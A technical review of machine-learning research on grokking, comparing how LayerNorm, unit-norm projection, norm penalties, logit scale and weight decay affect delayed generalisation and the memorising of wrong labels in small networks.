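In 575-lab's trained network, the numbers' distances from the centre of each circle varied by only 5–8%. If Singh and colleagues' networks are similar, the numbers' norms differ little by the end of training. In that case, normalising the values must help either earlier in training or by changing the size all the vectors share.

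Normalising the queries and keys had the opposite effect. Singh and colleagues found that it lowered the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. Two equal weights have an entropy of 0.69, while weights of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. A network will struggle to add two numbers if it attends almost entirely to one of them.

LayerNorm may sharpen attention by making vectors longer. The singular values reported by 575-lab imply that a number's embedding lies about 1.5 from the average embedding. At width 128, LayerNorm gives vectors a norm of about 11.3. Lengthening both a query input and a key input from 1.5 to 11.3 would increase their attention score more than fiftyfold, unless the weights shrank to compensate. Consistent with this account, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* prevented sharpening by fixing all the attention weights at one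 third in networks with LayerNorm, and every run reached 100% test accuracy without the usual delay.

This would also explain why normalising all the attention inputs made little difference, since the benefit for values and the harm for queries and keys could roughly cancel. The same harm could explain why adding attention normalisation slowed a network that already had LayerNorm at the MLP input.

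Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm changed little, so subtracting the mean is probably not what speeds up grokking. Networks with three layers and width 64 showed a similar pattern, though their loss curves had more sudden spikes. Singh and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply beyond modular addition and adaptive optimisers such as AdamW.

*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) provides independent evidence that LayerNorm matters. Without LayerNorm, its transformer, trained on a task with modulus 97, did not grok within 100,000 epochs. With LayerNorm, it grokked after about 8,000 epochs, or 7,500 if the LayerNorm had a learned gain and bias. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from the normalisation itself. The size of the effect must depend on the set-up, though, because the networks of Nanda and colleagues and of 575-lab grokked after about 10,000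 epochs without LayerNorm.

### Other reasons why LayerNorm could speed up grokking

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* attributes the faster generalisation that Singh and colleagues found to less reliance on activation scale. This is plausible, but LayerNorm changes several things at once.

Singh and colleagues report that LayerNorm at the MLP input strongly reduced the probe loss. This doesn't settle whether the MLP in LayerNorm networks uses input size, because the paper does not make clear where the probe divides by the norm. If it divides before LayerNorm, LayerNorm cancels the division, and the probe loss equals the ordinary loss whatever the network has learned. If it divides afterwards, the norm drops from about 11.3 to 1, and a bias-free MLP's output shrinks about elevenfold. A low probe loss would then show that the network tolerates that shrinkage well.

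The overall size of the signal is another possible cause. In a separate experiment without LayerNorm, Singh and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. With the learning rate fixed, the network generalised earlier when the constant was larger. AdamW largely cancels the constant's effect on the size of the weight updates, so they attribute the earlier generalisation to the softmax, which gives the highest logit more probability when the logits are scaled up. LayerNorm at the MLP input can also change the size of the logits, because it changes the length of the vectors the MLP receives.

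A fair comparison would include a network without LayerNorm that multiplies every MLP input by the same constant, chosen to keep the average norm at 11.3. This would preserve the differences in norm between examples. If this network grokked as early as the one with LayerNorm, those differences could not explain the delay.

Truong and colleagues offer evidence for a third cause, the norm of the weights. They trained a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm and recorded its total weight norm when it grokked. They then repeated the training with the norm held at a fixed multiple of that value. The median network grokked after 718 steps when the norm was held 15% below the recorded value, 6,608 steps when it was held at that value, and 73,966 steps when it was held 15% above. With LayerNorm, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the time to grok by a factor of about two at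 most.

A network without LayerNorm may generalise late because weight decay takes time to shrink its weights, and LayerNorm may shorten this delay. The clamp changes the MLP's input norms, the sharpness of attention and the size of the logits together, so it does not show which of them causes the delay. The MLP's reliance on input norm could be part of the mechanism, but it isn't needed to explain the result.

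The two fastest variants, which had LayerNorm at the MLP input, also differed from the others in having "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss during training. This further complicates the comparison, because Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that slingshots may themselves act as regularisation.

### Scale sensitivity and compressible features

Singh and colleagues connect sensitivity to scale with how compressible a network's features are. They examined the final vector y + MLP(y) at the equals sign for all the training pairs, and asked how many directions account for most of its variation. Their main measure, the effective rank, is

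effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total squared size of these vectors. If ten directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 10. If one has 91% and nine others have 1% each, it is only 1.65.

The network with LayerNorm only at the MLP input developed compressible features first, followed by the one with LayerNorm at both the MLP and attention inputs. Normalising only the attention inputs did not produce a lower minimum than using no LayerNorm, but the network came within 10% of its own minimum slightly sooner. Stronger weight decay also led to earlier generalisation and greater compression. Singh and colleagues conclude that networks sensitive to the scale of MLP inputs generalise more slowly and have less compressible features.

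This association would probably appear even if norms played no part in memorising. Nanda and colleagues' finished network uses ten directions to produce its logits, two for each frequency. Any network that replaces memorised answers with such a solution is likely to become more compressible, so comparing a few variants that grok at different times cannot show that sensitivity to norms kept the features spread out.

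The timing of compression is also less simple than these results suggest, because it can change when LayerNorm is added. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) measured the effective rank of the embeddings in a bias-free transformer learning addition modulo 59, with and without LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm, 87% of the total fall in effective rank had happened by the time of grokking, when test accuracy reached 90%. With LayerNorm, only 25% had happened by then.

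LayerNorm thus delayed most of the compression until after grokking. Truong used few seeds, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. The finding is compatible with Singh and colleagues' ordering. They compared when different networks compressed, whereas Truong compared when each network compressed with when it grokked. A network that groks very early can compress before the others and still do most of its compressing after it groks. The two papers also took different measurements, one of the final vectors and the other of the embedding matrix.

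The audit casts doubt on the minimum ranks that Singh and colleagues used as reference points. In Truong's longer runs of a transformer without LayerNorm, the embeddings settled a median of about 27,000 steps after grokking. The final vectors may settle sooner, but Singh and colleagues stopped at 10,000 epochs, so some of their networks may not have reached their lowest rank. In 575-lab's run, by contrast, the embeddings' frequencies had stopped changing by epoch 15,000, about 5,000 epochs after grokking.

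Truong also tested whether LayerNorm delays compression because it removes the norm. Truong added RMS normalisation to the embeddings alone, and decided in advance to accept this explanation only if less than 40% of the compression came before grokking. In the test, 90% came before grokking, about the same as without normalisation. Removing the embeddings' norms was therefore not enough to cause the delay, which could come from LayerNorm's mean subtraction, its learned gain or its place before each layer. Truong did not normalise the MLP's input, where Singh and colleagues found the largest effect on grokking.

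## Experiments that fix or penalise vector length during training

Researchers can also control length throughout training, by forcing every residual vector to have norm 1 or by penalising vectors that get too long. Networks trained in these ways often grok much sooner. One explanation is that length helps networks memorise. Another is that length affects the size of the logits, and large logits can delay generalisation even when a network's norms contain no information about individual examples.

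### Lowering the loss by enlarging the logits

A network that already answers its training examples correctly can lower its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same number. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this naive loss minimisation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. If there are two possible answers and the right one's logit leads by m, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so doubling a lead of 2 lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. On an unseen example where the right answer trails by 2, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. The training loss therefore falls and the test loss rises, although the network has stored nothing new.

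A network can scale up its logits by enlarging its weights. In a ReLU network with three weight matrices and no biases, making every weight 10% larger multiplies the logits by 1.1³, or about 1.33. Prieto and colleagues measured how closely training updates matched the direction of such an enlargement in networks learning modular addition. After the networks had fitted their training data, the cosine similarity rose as high as 0.9 in the output layers. A similarity of 1 would mean that the update only enlarged the weights.

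This growth can eventually stop learning. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits, so when the right answer's lead, m, exceeds about 16.6, adding e⁻ᵐ to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the right answer's logit no longer receives a gradient. To prevent this "softmax collapse", Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. For logits of 10 and −10, softmax gives the second answer a probability of about two in a billion, while their version gives it 0.8%. With this change, an MLP that had stayed at chance on unseen sums grokked without weight decay.

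The delay remained because the network could still enlarge its logits. Prieto and colleagues therefore removed the part of each update that pointed along the current weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first overfitting. The network could still give different examples vectors of different lengths, so that freedom does not in itself cause a delay.

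Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, kept the ordinary loss but calculated it so that the small term no longer vanishes. The right answer's lead then levelled off at about 18 with weight decay, but kept rising without it. The correction also removed slingshots, the loss spikes that Singh and colleagues saw in their two fastest variants. The spikes seem unlikely to explain those variants' speed, because they only slowed grokking in Barron and colleagues' networks with weight decay.

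### Weight norm and the length of the delay

Prieto and colleagues' method acts on the weights, whereas Singh and colleagues' probe acts on activations, the vectors the weights produce. Only activation norms could help an MLP layer tell training examples apart, because they can differ between examples, while the weight norm at any moment is the same for all of them.

The two kinds of norm can also change independently. Suppose an MLP layer has no biases, and W₁ and W₂ each have norm 10, for a combined norm of 14.1. Doubling W₁ and halving W₂ raises the combined norm to 20.6 and doubles the values of the hidden neurons, but the layer's output stays the same. LayerNorm makes the two norms even more independent, because weights that feed only into a LayerNorm can triple without affecting anything after it.

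Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, use weight norm to explain how long grokking takes. They argue that memorising sums takes larger weights than the Fourier solution does. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights after the training loss has reached zero, and the network generalises once they are small enough. The delay after memorisation is then roughly

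delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V_post) / γ

where V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its training data, V_post is the squared norm after grokking, and γ is the fraction of the squared norm that disappears at each step.

For addition modulo 97, the squared norm averaged 4,297 at memorisation and 307 after grokking, a ratio whose natural logarithm is 2.64. Weight decay alone removed 0.1% of each weight per step, or about 0.2% of the squared norm. Dividing 2.64 by 0.002 gives a predicted delay of 1,320 steps, while the measured delay averaged 950. Across 49 runs with seven different moduli, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. However, the squared norm fell by only about 0.145% per step, and using that rate raises the prediction to about 1,800 steps. The formula is therefore better at ranking delays than at predicting their length.

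The account also fits some cases outside addition. For multiplication modulo 97, the norm at memorisation was much larger (9,622) and the delay was longer (3,320 steps). In sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits have an odd or even sum, the weights were still growing after the network had fitted its training data, and there was no delay.

Khanh and colleagues also offer a proof that grokking requires the weight norm to fall. The proof covers training with weight decay and assumes that the loss on unseen examples stays high as long as the weights are larger than the general solution needs. The claim fails outside those conditions. Prieto and colleagues' networks with the modified softmax grokked while their weight norm rose substantially, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking with rising weight norms and no weight decay.

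Even when the weight norm falls, the fall may be a result of generalisation rather than its cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this possibility and proposes that the cause is instead the effective learning rate, which is how far an update turns the weights. An update of length 1 turns a weight vector of norm 10 by about 6 degrees, but one of norm 50 by only about 1 degree. In the paper's experiments, networks whose weights were periodically rescaled generalised quickly without the strong weight decay that other networks needed.

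This cannot fully explain Truong and colleagues' results with fixed weight norms. Raising the norm by 15% reduces the turning angle by only about 13%, yet it made their transformer take roughly ten times as long to grok. The norm had to stay fixed to have such a large effect. When they rescaled an MLP's weights once and then let training continue, the time to grok changed by no more than about 15%.

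*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Khanh, 2026) combines the weight norm of one partly trained network with the weight direction of another, then continues training. In all 40 cases, the final network's frequencies resembled those of the network that supplied the direction. The time to grok moved only about 30% of the way towards that of the network that supplied the norm. Weight norm thus affects when these networks generalise, while weight direction largely determines which solution they find. Neither result shows whether MLP layers use the norms of their inputs.

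### Keeping every residual vector at norm 1

In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Alper Yıldırım trains a transformer that divides the residual vector by its norm after the embedding and after each layer adds its output. The readout, the last matrix, has one weight vector for each possible answer, and these also have norm 1. Each logit is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the final residual vector and an answer's weight vector, so it always lies between −10 and 10.

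The table gives the average number of epochs, over ten seeds, before the networks generalised. For multiplication, generalising means reaching 95% test accuracy. S5 is a task about rearranging five objects.

| Task and learning rate | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Norm 1, with weight decay | Norm 1, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 0.0001 | 54,160 | 51,240 | 2,400 | 2,480 |
| Addition, 0.0006 | 7,800 | 7,300 | 1,560 | 820 |
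| Multiplication | 28,220 | 31,360 | 2,320 | 2,200 |
| S5, 0.001 | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | 38,250 (8 of 10 runs) | Never | Never |

On addition at the lower learning rate, the network with norm 1 and no weight decay was about 22 times as fast as the one with LayerNorm. Raising the learning rate made the LayerNorm network nearly seven times faster and cut the norm-1 network's advantage to less than tenfold. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how well the LayerNorm network is tuned.

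Training and test accuracy rose together in the norm-1 networks on addition and multiplication, so there was no separate period of memorising. The networks still used the Fourier solution, since keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the logits preserved over 99% of their accuracy.

The MLP in a LayerNorm network already receives normalised vectors, so the extra speed over LayerNorm cannot come from hiding the residual norm from the MLP. The difference is in the residual stream outside the MLP, whose norm can still grow under LayerNorm. Yıldırım argues that networks enlarge their logits through this growth, and found that a LayerNorm network still had a long delay before generalising when only its readout weights had norm 1. But in the earlier experiments with fixed attention weights, a LayerNorm network generalised without the usual delay even though its residual norms were free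 to grow.

Yıldırım also connects the results to Khanh and colleagues' formula, arguing that a network whose activations are confined to norm 1 cannot form a memorising solution with large weights. The paper reports no weight norms, however, and dividing activations by their norm does not limit the weights inside the attention and MLP layers. The formula also describes how weight decay shrinks the weights, so it does little to explain networks that grokked in 2,480 epochs without weight decay.

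### Penalising long and short vectors

*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, by Tiwari, Chauhan and Manjot Singh, uses a softer constraint. For a vector h with d entries, it adds to the loss

λ (‖h‖ − √d)² / d

The penalty is zero when the vector's norm is √d (about 22.6 at width 512) and rises to λ when the norm is twice that. Most of the experiments used λ = 0.05.

The analysis splits the gradient at h into a radial part, which changes the vector's length, and an angular part, which turns it. If h is (3, 4) and the gradient is (1, 2), the radial part is (1.32, 1.76) and the angular part is (−0.32, 0.24). The radial part accounts for 97% of the gradient's squared length. For a random gradient in d dimensions, this share would be 1/d on average. With the penalty, it was about 0.15 times 1/d.

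Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as learning redirected from length to direction. However, they measured the gradient of the whole loss, including the penalty. The penalty acts along the radius and opposes the growth in length that the original loss encourages. Once the two nearly cancel, the radial part of the gradient will be small whether or not this helps the network generalise.

The next table shows when the networks generalised. The transformers and the MLP learned addition modulo 97 from half of the pairs. The nanoGPT network, a small transformer language model with 10 million parameters, learned to add three-digit numbers.

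| Network | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (strong weight decay in the comparison run) | 15,540 epochs | 2,460 epochs |
| Transformer without LayerNorm | Not within 100,000 epochs | 14,500 epochs |
| Transformer with LayerNorm, no gain or bias | 8,000 epochs | 5,200 epochs |
| Transformer with LayerNorm, gain and bias | 7,500 epochs | 4,200 epochs |
| nanoGPT | 22,500 steps | 9,800 steps |

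The table implies a gain of about 6.3-fold for the MLP. That figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 6,167 epochs for what appears to be the same penalised network, which would make the gain only 2.5-fold. In the transformers, LayerNorm alone helped more than the penalty alone.

Making vectors shorter was much less effective. With a penalty that pushed activations towards zero, the MLP generalised after about 15,000 epochs, hardly sooner than with strong weight decay. Keeping vectors near a particular length seems to matter more, perhaps because it keeps the signals between layers at a workable size.

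In the transformers with LayerNorm, the penalty was applied to the output of each attention and MLP layer before that output was added to the residual stream. LayerNorm had already normalised the MLP's input, so the further gain must come from something other than removing the norm from that input, as with Yıldırım's networks. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty changes several properties of the network together and that their evidence for the cause is correlational.

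The benefit may also be limited to tasks with delayed generalisation. On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, the penalty raised a character-level language model's validation loss slightly, from 1.585 to 1.608.

### Separating length from the size of the logits

Yıldırım's design changes several things at once. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained 960 networks to separate them. Their main experiment used a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm on addition modulo 113. They varied four factors:

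- projection, which divides residual vectors by their norm
- readout normalisation, which gives each answer's weight vector norm 1
- the logit scale, a constant of 1 or 10 that multiplies the logits
- weight decay, either 1 or 0

They trained ten networks for each of the 16 combinations. The table gives the epoch at which test accuracy first exceeded 95%, averaged over the runs that did so within 50,000 epochs.

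| Weight decay | Readout normalised | Logit scale | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |
| No | No | 1 | Never | Never |
| No | No | 10 | Never | Never |
| No | Yes | 1 | Never | 911 (9 of 10 runs) |
| No | Yes | 10 | Never | 1,240 |

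With weight decay, networks without projection still grokked, so projection is not necessary, but they took between 8 and 37 times as long as projected networks. Projection is not sufficient either, since none of the 20 projected networks with neither weight decay nor a normalised readout grokked in time, even though their MLPs received only vectors of norm 1.

Hampton and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but their results fit naive loss minimisation. Networks grokked only when something limited the growth of their logits. Weight decay limits this growth by shrinking the weights. Projection and readout normalisation limit it when used together, because each logit is then a cosine multiplied by a constant. With projection alone, the readout weights can still grow, and with readout normalisation alone, the residual vectors can still grow.

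Logit size may also explain part of the difference in speed. Suppose the readout is normalised and the logit scale is 10. If an unprojected network's final vector has norm 10, its logits can reach 100, while projection limits them to 10. Hampton and colleagues call this a confound between geometry and output scale, because projection both confines vectors to a sphere and makes the logits smaller.

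They also tried eight logit scales in projected networks with weight decay and a normalised readout. Networks with scales from 1 to 10 needed similar numbers of epochs, between 580 and 820. At a scale of 100, the average was 7,422 epochs, not far from the 9,420 that unprojected networks needed at a scale of 10. In that comparison, the size of the logits could account for most of projection's advantage.

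The unprojected networks complicate this explanation. Raising their logit scale from 1 to 10 made them faster, as it did for Singh and colleagues' networks, but it should have slowed them down if their logits were already too large. The networks might have compensated with shorter residual vectors, but Hampton and colleagues do not report those lengths.

Hampton and colleagues switched projection on or off everywhere at once, so one cannot tell from their results how much of the gain comes from the MLP's input. Applying projection at one place at a time would help separate the effects. Projecting only the vector that enters the readout would limit the logits and leave the MLP's input norm free. Projecting only the copy that enters the MLP would constrain that norm without limiting the logits.

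The results from Hampton and colleagues also weaken the link that Singh and colleagues drew between sensitivity to scale and features that are hard to compress. In a separate comparison of 20 networks, Hampton and colleagues measured the effective rank of the number embeddings after 50,000 epochs. The rank averaged 80 in the complete spherical design and 23 in the slow network without normalisation, though the spherical design also started with Fourier features in its embeddings. All the spherical networks had grokked, compared with 2 of the 10 others. Fast generalisation therefore does not require compressed embeddings, although Singh and colleagues measured the final residual vectors rather than the embeddings.

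### Memorising when every vector has norm 1

Yıldırım's S5 experiment bears most directly on whether memorisation requires vector length. S5 is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the result of applying one after the other. It trained on 4,320 of the 14,400 ordered pairs.

All the norm-1 networks answered every training question correctly, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near chance for 100,000 epochs. They fitted thousands of examples without any differences in norm in the residual stream, so length is not necessary for memorisation, at least at this scale.

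An MLP can respond differently to thousands of random directions in 128 dimensions without any information about length. Two such directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.09 in size. The earlier one-frequency example, where normalisation made many pairs identical, had only two dimensions.

Hampton and colleagues' results on addition modulo 59 support the same conclusion. None of their ten spherical networks passed 95% test accuracy, and their best test accuracies averaged 30.0%. The training set contained 30% of all pairs, so for about 30% of the unseen pairs it included the same two numbers in reverse order. A network that memorised its training pairs and ignored their order would therefore score about 30%. These networks had probably done that, even though projection often speeds up learning on addition.

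Some spherical networks generalised and then got worse on unseen data, even though their vectors were kept at norm 1. Of 25 two-layer networks that had passed 95% test accuracy on addition modulo 113, five ended below that level while still answering every training question correctly.

Yıldırım attributes the failure on S5 to a mismatch between the constraint and the task. Modular addition has a solution based on circles, whereas successful S5 networks use more complicated structures. This is plausible, but subtraction modulo 113 also has a solution based on circles, and only one of Hampton and colleagues' ten spherical networks learned it. The order of the inputs matters in both S5 and subtraction, but not in addition or multiplication, so the difficulty might instead lie in how these networks represent order.

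Spherical networks also grokked less reliably when they were deeper. On addition modulo 113, all ten one-layer spherical networks grokked, but only three of ten did with three layers, and none did with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers. At least eight of ten ordinary networks grokked at every depth from two layers upwards. The two designs also differed in their readout, weight decay and starting embeddings, so projection may not be responsible for the difference.

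Given these failures, it is hard to argue that networks generally memorise by using vector length and that projection prevents this. Yıldırım's argument that free norms encourage memorising also depends on calling the pizza algorithm memorisation-heavy, although networks that use it can answer unseen sums perfectly. The fast results on addition and multiplication better support the narrower claim that limiting the size of vectors and logits can favour a general solution when the task has a suitable one.

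Although a network can memorise through direction when length is fixed, an unconstrained network might still use length to memorise. A more direct test would compare how quickly projected and unprojected networks fit random answers, with their logits matched in size. Random answers have no general solution, so any difference in speed would reflect the ability to memorise.

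## Experiments on normalisation and the memorising of wrong labels

Giving wrong labels to a small share of the training examples is a milder test than training on random answers. The network can learn the rule from the correctly labelled examples, but it can fit a wrong label only by memorising it.

Suppose a network sorts short messages by emotion, and an experimenter relabels a joyful training message as "fear". If the trained network answers "fear" for this message, it has memorised the wrong label. If it answers "joy", it has followed the rule despite the label, and if it answers "anger", it has done neither. Several groups have used this design to test whether normalisation makes networks memorise more, and reached conflicting conclusions.

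### LayerNorm without its gain and bias

Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, fine-tuned 13 pre-trained transformers, each on one of six datasets (three of text and three of images). Six of the transformers were Post-LN language models, including BERT, and seven were Pre-LN models, four for language and three for images. In the main experiments, 1% of the training examples had a random wrong label.

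The experiments compared each ordinary model with a version whose LayerNorms had no gain or bias. The paper calls this "LN removal", but the normalisation itself stayed in place and hid the norm of the residual stream from the MLP layers in both versions.

The table shows results for BERT and for GPT-Neo, a Pre-LN model, on 16,000 messages labelled with emotions. The ordinary versions memorised every wrong label. The last three columns show how the versions without gain and bias classified the mislabelled messages. The bottom two rows are for models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, instead of Adam.

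| Experiment | Model | Test accuracy with, then without, gain and bias | Wrong label | True label | Some other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong labels | BERT | 91.7%, 92.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| 2% wrong labels | GPT-Neo | 91.4%, 84.9% | 66.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| 5% wrong labels | BERT | 90.4%, 91.3% | 27.0% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 5% wrong labels | GPT-Neo | 90.4%, 82.6% | 67.5% | 11.0% | 21.5% |
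| Muon | BERT | 92.0%, 92.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Muon | GPT-Neo | 91.7%, 85.6% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 38.1% |

Singhal and Kim conclude that removing the gain and bias suppresses memorisation in Post-LN models and restores the true labels, but makes memorisation worse and learning unstable in Pre-LN models. The results for BERT, a Post-LN model, fit this conclusion. The claim about Pre-LN models is misleading, because GPT-Neo, which is Pre-LN, also memorised fewer wrong labels, about a third fewer with Adam and two thirds fewer with Muon. However, its accuracy on unseen messages fell, which widened the gap between training and test accuracy, and they treat a wider gap as a sign of more memorisation.

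The two models differed more in the labels they gave in place of the wrong ones. In the 2% experiment, BERT gave the true label for 96% of the mislabelled messages it had not memorised, while GPT-Neo did so for only 50%. GPT-Neo had become worse at the task as a whole.

Pre-training may explain part of the damage. The models' other weights had been trained together with the gains and biases, so deleting them changed the input of every attention and MLP layer. The learning rate in fine-tuning, 0.00002, may have been too small to repair the change. This doesn't explain why the damage was greater in Pre-LN models.

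Some models did not follow the pattern. DistilBERT, a smaller Post-LN model, memorised the wrong labels even without gain and bias. In two Pre-LN models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa-PreLayerNorm, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank because the models could no longer fit the training data well.

Singhal and Kim also removed the gains and biases from only the first, middle or last third of the layers. Removing them from the first third generally had the largest effect. It reduced memorisation most in DeBERTa, a Post-LN model, and harmed test accuracy most in DeiT, a Pre-LN image model. In DistilBERT it only delayed memorisation, though for longer than removing them from later layers did.

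Singhal and Kim explain both patterns by the gradient of the loss at each LayerNorm's input, which measures how much a small change there would affect the loss. These gradients were larger in early layers. They were also larger on test examples than on memorised wrong labels, especially in Pre-LN models, so Singhal and Kim infer that LayerNorm in those models mainly helps the model learn.

That inference is weak, because the model already fits a memorised example, and this alone makes the gradient small. The gradient at the label's logit equals the label's predicted probability minus 1, so it is −0.001 when that probability is 99.9% and −0.1 when it is 90%. A hundredfold difference between two examples can therefore come from how well the model fits each one, regardless of what LayerNorm contributes.

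### The same change in models trained from scratch

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, had already removed layer normalisation's gain and bias from models trained from scratch, most of them Pre-LN transformers. The simpler models did as well or better on six of eight datasets. The BLEU score for English–Vietnamese translation rose from 31.2 to 31.6, and accuracy at sorting film reviews into five classes rose from 39.2% to 40.5%.

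On the Vietnamese task and on Wikipedia text, the models with gain and bias had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss. Xu and colleagues concluded that gain and bias increase the risk of overfitting. Singhal and Kim present their own Pre-LN results as contradicting this, but they removed gains that GPT-Neo had been using. Xu and colleagues trained their models without gains from the beginning, so the other weights could adapt.

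The studies also measured different things. Xu and colleagues used no wrong labels. A higher validation loss does not prove that a model has memorised more examples, because larger logits alone can raise it.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues bears more directly on norms. LayerNorm gives the next layer a vector of standard size. When gradients are computed, it also removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen its input, because a longer input would produce the same output. They kept the first effect and switched off the second by treating the mean and standard deviation as constants in the gradient calculation. None of the versions compared here has a gain or bias.

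| Task | No normalisation | Standard size only | Standard size and normal gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 34.0 | 33.9 | 35.5 |
| English–Vietnamese translation (BLEU) | 28.4 | 27.7 | 31.6 |
| Film reviews, five classes (accuracy) | 38.6% | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| Sentence parsing (accuracy) | 88.3% | 89.8% | 89.2% |

On the translation task, giving every layer inputs of standard size did not help, and the whole benefit of normalisation depended on the gradients. On the other two tasks, standard size alone accounted for most or all of the gain. So normalisation can help a network for reasons other than preventing the next layer from using the norm. The faster grokking that Singh and colleagues saw with LayerNorm at the MLP input may also have another cause.

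### Batch normalisation and privacy

Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) studied batch normalisation rather than LayerNorm in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*. Both operations subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation and apply a gain and bias. Batch normalisation calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each neuron, across a batch of examples, whereas LayerNorm calculates them across the entries of one example's vector.

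As a result, batch normalisation does not hide differences in norm. In a batch of two examples, (3, 4) and (6, 8), the first entries have mean 4.5 and standard deviation 1.5, and the second entries have mean 6 and standard deviation 2. Batch normalisation turns the examples into (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which a later layer can easily tell apart. LayerNorm would turn both into (−1, 1).

Doan and colleagues trained five kinds of image classifier on four datasets, with 5% to 30% of the labels wrong. In every combination, the networks with batch normalisation fitted more of the wrong labels than those without it. At a learning rate ten times higher, this held in 18 of the 20 combinations. The networks with batch normalisation also memorised more at equal numbers of training steps and at equal test loss, so faster training alone does not seem to explain the difference.

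They also tested privacy with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether an example was in its training data. The attack did better against networks with batch normalisation, by around 5% when some labels were wrong and by at least 1% on clean data. The difference remained when the networks had the same accuracy on clean data.

Their explanation depends mainly on the gain γ. With batch normalisation, a neuron's value h affects the logits through γ(h − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the batch's mean and standard deviation, so a change in h reaches the logits multiplied by γ/σ. The gradient for the neuron's weights contains the same factor, so a training step moves an unusual example's logit about (γ/σ)² times as far as it would without batch normalisation.

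Accounting for an unusual example's own effect on μ and σ slightly reduces this factor. If γ is 1, σ is 0.5, the batch has 256 examples and the example lies five standard deviations from the mean, this correction lowers the factor from 4 to about 3.2.

This would speed up learning on ordinary examples too, but Doan and colleagues argue that mislabelled and unusual examples benefit more, because they keep pushing γ up until the network fits them, while σ depends mostly on typical examples. When they added a penalty on γ/σ to the loss, accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the correctly labelled examples stayed close to 100%. The penalty left the normalisation in place and changed only the scale of its output, so the result is good evidence that this scale affects memorisation. But the same gain applies to every example, so it doesn't show that networks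 use differences in norm to tell examples apart.

LayerNorm also increased memorisation in these tests. ResNets fitted more wrong labels with LayerNorm than without normalisation, and so did a vision transformer, which processes pieces of an image as tokens. The next table gives the vision transformer's accuracy on the wrong labels.

| Dataset | 1% wrong, with LayerNorm | 1% wrong, without | 5% wrong, with LayerNorm | 5% wrong, without |
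|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.3% | 5.5% | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 99.3% | 5.5% | 99.5% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 99.7% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 100% | 49.4% | 99.9% | 46.6% |

Unlike Singhal and Kim, Doan and colleagues removed the whole LayerNorm here. Researchers have removed normalisation from an already trained GPT-2, but transformers are hard to train without it, so the network without LayerNorm may have been worse at fitting all labels, not just wrong ones. Its accuracy on clean images would help show whether it was. The network had probably learned something about the digits, because random guessing would match about 10% of the wrong labels and it matched only 5.5% in the 1% experiment. On CIFAR-100, it still memorised nearly half of the wrong labels.

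### Wrong answers in modular addition

In modular addition, researchers can see which neurons memorise. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. In one experiment, they used half of all number pairs for training and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularisation, the network fitted nearly all the training answers, right and wrong, and also answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

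Some neurons had periodic weights, as in the Fourier solution, and computed the true answers. Others had irregular weights and memorised the wrong ones. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers but stayed accurate on unseen pairs. Deleting the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect. With strong weight decay, nearly all the neurons became periodic, and the network gave the true answers even for pairs it had been trained on with wrong ones.

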